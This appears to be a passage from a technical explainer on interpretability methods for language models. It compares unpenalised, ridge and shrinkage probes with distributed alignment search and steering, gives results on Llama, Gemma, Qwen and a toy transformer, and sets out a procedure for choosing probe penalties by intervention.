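Emneby and colleagues limit their theory to continuous targets, but the same formula applies to linear regression on yes-or-no labels coded as numbers. Without a penalty, the regression gives the LDA direction, and with a very large penalty it gives the difference of means. The lack of a penalty probably helps explain why LDA did so badly in Arora and colleagues' tests, where they fitted each direction on only 400 examples. Logistic regression needs a separate derivation.

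### Fitting a direction by its effect

A more direct approach is to search for the direction whose interventions have the right effect. Distributed alignment search, from Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, does this by gradient descent. For a single direction, it works as follows:

1. Freeze the model and start from a random direction $v$.
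2. Run the model on a base input, but replace the activation's component along $v$ with the component from a source input.
3. Compare the output with the one that would be correct if the base input had the source's value for the property.
4. Adjust $v$ to reduce the difference, and repeat over many pairs of inputs.

The search uses labels to work out the correct output in step 3, but it doesn't measure how well $v$ predicts those labels. Geiger and colleagues' general version learns a rotation of the whole activation and swaps several of the rotated coordinates at once.

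### Birth years and a toy transformer

Emneby and colleagues used alignment search as a benchmark for probes on two models. In Llama-2-7B, they predicted 8,000 people's birth years from the layer 8 activation at the last token of each name. To intervene, they gave the model a person's name followed by "was born in 19" and swapped the activation's component along the direction with another person's. The intervention loss is the average squared difference, in decades, between the model's expected decade after the swap and the other person's true decade.

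The second model was a small transformer trained on sequences from a random process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, it has to track how likely each state is. Researchers can calculate these probabilities exactly, so they know what the output should be after any intervention.

| Model | Direction | Prediction error | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to alignment search |
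|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No penalty | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | Alignment search | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | – |
| Toy transformer | No penalty | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | Alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.72 | – |

(For the toy transformer, each method finds a plane instead of a single direction, and the angle is the larger of the two between the planes.)

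In Llama, the unpenalised probe had the lowest prediction error on the data used to fit it, but its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. That corresponds to a typical error of 3.7 decades. The ridge probe reduced the typical error to 2.7 decades, and alignment search reduced it to 2.5.

The unpenalised direction had no effect largely because people's activations hardly differ along it. Their standard deviation is about 13 times larger along the ridge direction, so a swap there moves the activation much further. Emneby and colleagues also ran alignment search over combinations of the 100 components to which the unpenalised probe gave most weight. These held 35% of the probe's squared weight, but the search found no direction that affected the answer.

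Good predictions on new data are not enough to show that the model uses a probe's direction. In the toy transformer, interventions along the unpenalised probe's directions did almost nothing, even though its error on held-out sequences was 0.0004, less than a tenth of the ridge probe's 0.0049. In Llama, by contrast, testing the probe on new people would have given some warning. When Emneby and colleagues held out a fifth of the data, the unpenalised probe's error on it was 0.38, compared with 0.28 for ridge.

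In the toy result, which is an extreme case, one component with a variance of about $10^{-18}$ held 91.5% of the unpenalised probe's squared weight. Differences that small may be little more than rounding error. Sampling noise can't explain why such components correlate with the target in the main toy experiment, because the researchers fitted the probe on every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. They leave the cause open.

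The evidence for ridge also comes from only one property in one language model. Emneby and colleagues chose the penalty from a range of values by lowest intervention loss, so the result doesn't show that a researcher could find a good penalty from prediction error alone. They measured intervention loss without separate test data, which may make alignment search in particular look better than it is. Even the best direction left nearly half of Llama's original loss. The derivation proves that unpenalised regression tends to put weight on components that hardly vary, but not that ridge finds the directions the model uses or that those directions have high variance.

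### How strong the penalty should be

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in the more recent models Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. They used shrinkage directions between LDA and the difference of means, with a penalty $\lambda$ added to the within-class variance along every direction. These are the same directions that ridge regression gives for yes-or-no labels, with $\lambda$ here in place of $\lambda/n$. A direction could look better just because it disturbed the model more, so they measured how much each push changed next-word predictions on neutral sentences and compared directions at equal levels of this side effect.

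The probes were most accurate when $\lambda$ was about equal to the average within-class variance ($\gamma \approx 0.5$ in the earlier shrinkage formula), with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98. The difference of means had AUCs of only 0.60 to 0.89. Steering worked best when $\lambda$ was 10 to 316 times the average variance ($\gamma$ from 0.91 to 0.997), which gives a direction much closer to the difference of means. The best steering direction lay closer to the difference of means in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

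How well the most accurate probe steered depended on the concept. For truthfulness, it had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, it steered about as well as the difference of means, and a direction between the two steered 27–56% better. But that advantage disappeared in two models and shrank in the third when Sadeghi and Becker probed and steered with matching texts. A researcher who wants to steer should therefore use a stronger penalty than the one that gives the most accurate probe, but has to find the exact strength by intervention.

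### Is a direction chosen by intervention evidence of a representation?

Alignment search optimises the output directly, so it can succeed without finding the direction the model normally uses. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed at chance. The search found nothing when the hidden layer was small, but as the layer grew far beyond the size of the input, it got better at changing the output as intended. A large enough random network apparently contains some direction that produces the intended change. The search can also succeed through the inactive pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe.

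Arora and colleagues measured this problem with control tasks. They replaced the two correct answers, such as "he" and "she", with unrelated words, "dog" and "give", and ran the search again. In the largest Pythia model, alignment search had an effect of 9.95 on the real tasks, compared with 3.42 for the logistic probe. Subtracting the effect on the control tasks left 2.48 for the search and 3.79 for the probe. Much of the search's advantage therefore came from its ability to make the model produce almost any output.

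More flexible searches make this worse. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, unrestricted nonlinear maps can match any neural network to any algorithm. A successful intervention is therefore informative only if the method could have failed, and restricting the search to one direction in the residual stream helps ensure that.

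Choosing a ridge penalty by intervention is much less likely to produce a false success. Emneby and colleagues had only about a dozen candidate directions, each fitted to predict birth year without information about the output. One of these was 26 degrees from the alignment-search direction, which is very unlikely to happen by chance in 4,096 dimensions. This agreement is better evidence that the model uses something near both directions than either intervention result alone.

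Showing that the model uses a direction does not establish what the direction represents. In Marks and Tegmark's smaller model, the difference of means for likely and unlikely text had a large effect on truth judgements, although a probe fitted on that text was often bad at recognising truth. Truth and likelihood had a correlation of 0.95 among the translation statements, so the test could hardly distinguish them. Geiger and colleagues found a similar problem in BERT. A set of directions appeared to represent whether one word's meaning implied another's, as "dog" implies "mammal", but further searching showed that it represented the identities of the two words.

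A researcher should therefore also intervene on inputs where the suspected alternative feature differs from the intended one. Negated statements would work for separating truth from how likely the text is, because "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but "France" is a likely word after "not in".

### Choosing a probe for a comparison

For a comparison between a trained model and its reference, the researcher can settle the fitting method before looking at the trained model:

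1. Fit probes with a range of penalties to the reference model, and include the difference of means.
2. Intervene along each direction on separate texts, at equal side effects, and choose the recipe and penalty that work best.
3. Fit a probe to the trained model with the same recipe, penalty, layer, token position and texts.
4. Repeat the intervention in the trained model, once with the reference model's direction and once with the new one.

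Choosing the penalty separately for each model could by itself produce a large rotation. In Emneby and colleagues' Llama experiment, the unpenalised and ridge directions in the same model were at least 58 degrees apart, since their angles to a third direction were 84.7 and 26.3 degrees. The safest choice is to set the penalty to a fixed multiple of the activations' average variance, because the same penalty can be strong in one model and negligible in another. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, the average within-class variance was about 0.01 in Llama and 4,000 to 7,000 in Gemma.

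If only the new direction works in the trained model, the direction that affects the output has probably moved. If both work equally well, a rotation between them may have little practical importance. If neither works, the trained model may no longer use the property at that layer, or the recipe may work less well on it than on the reference model. Repeating the penalty search on the trained model helps to distinguish these two explanations, as long as the researcher reports it separately from the planned comparison.

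The procedure also requires an output of the reference model that the intervention can change. If a base model rarely refuses, there is little refusal behavior to measure, so the researcher would need a related task, such as asking the model whether a request is harmful.

A larger effect after training may not be specific to the property either. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) studied function vectors, which make a model perform a task when added to its activations. Instruction tuning raised their average steering accuracy by 0.21 in Llama, 0.09 in Gemma and 0.07 in Mistral. Running the same intervention along directions for unrelated properties would show whether the trained model has become easier to steer in general.

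When a probe transfers well between unrelated models, that may be a poor guide to how well a transferred direction steers. Sadeghi and Becker used linear maps fitted on neutral text to carry directions between their three models. Transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own probe, while transferred differences of means had 44–93% of the steering effect of the target model's own difference of means. Some of that loss may come from the maps, which fitted the truthfulness and sentiment texts less well than neutral text.
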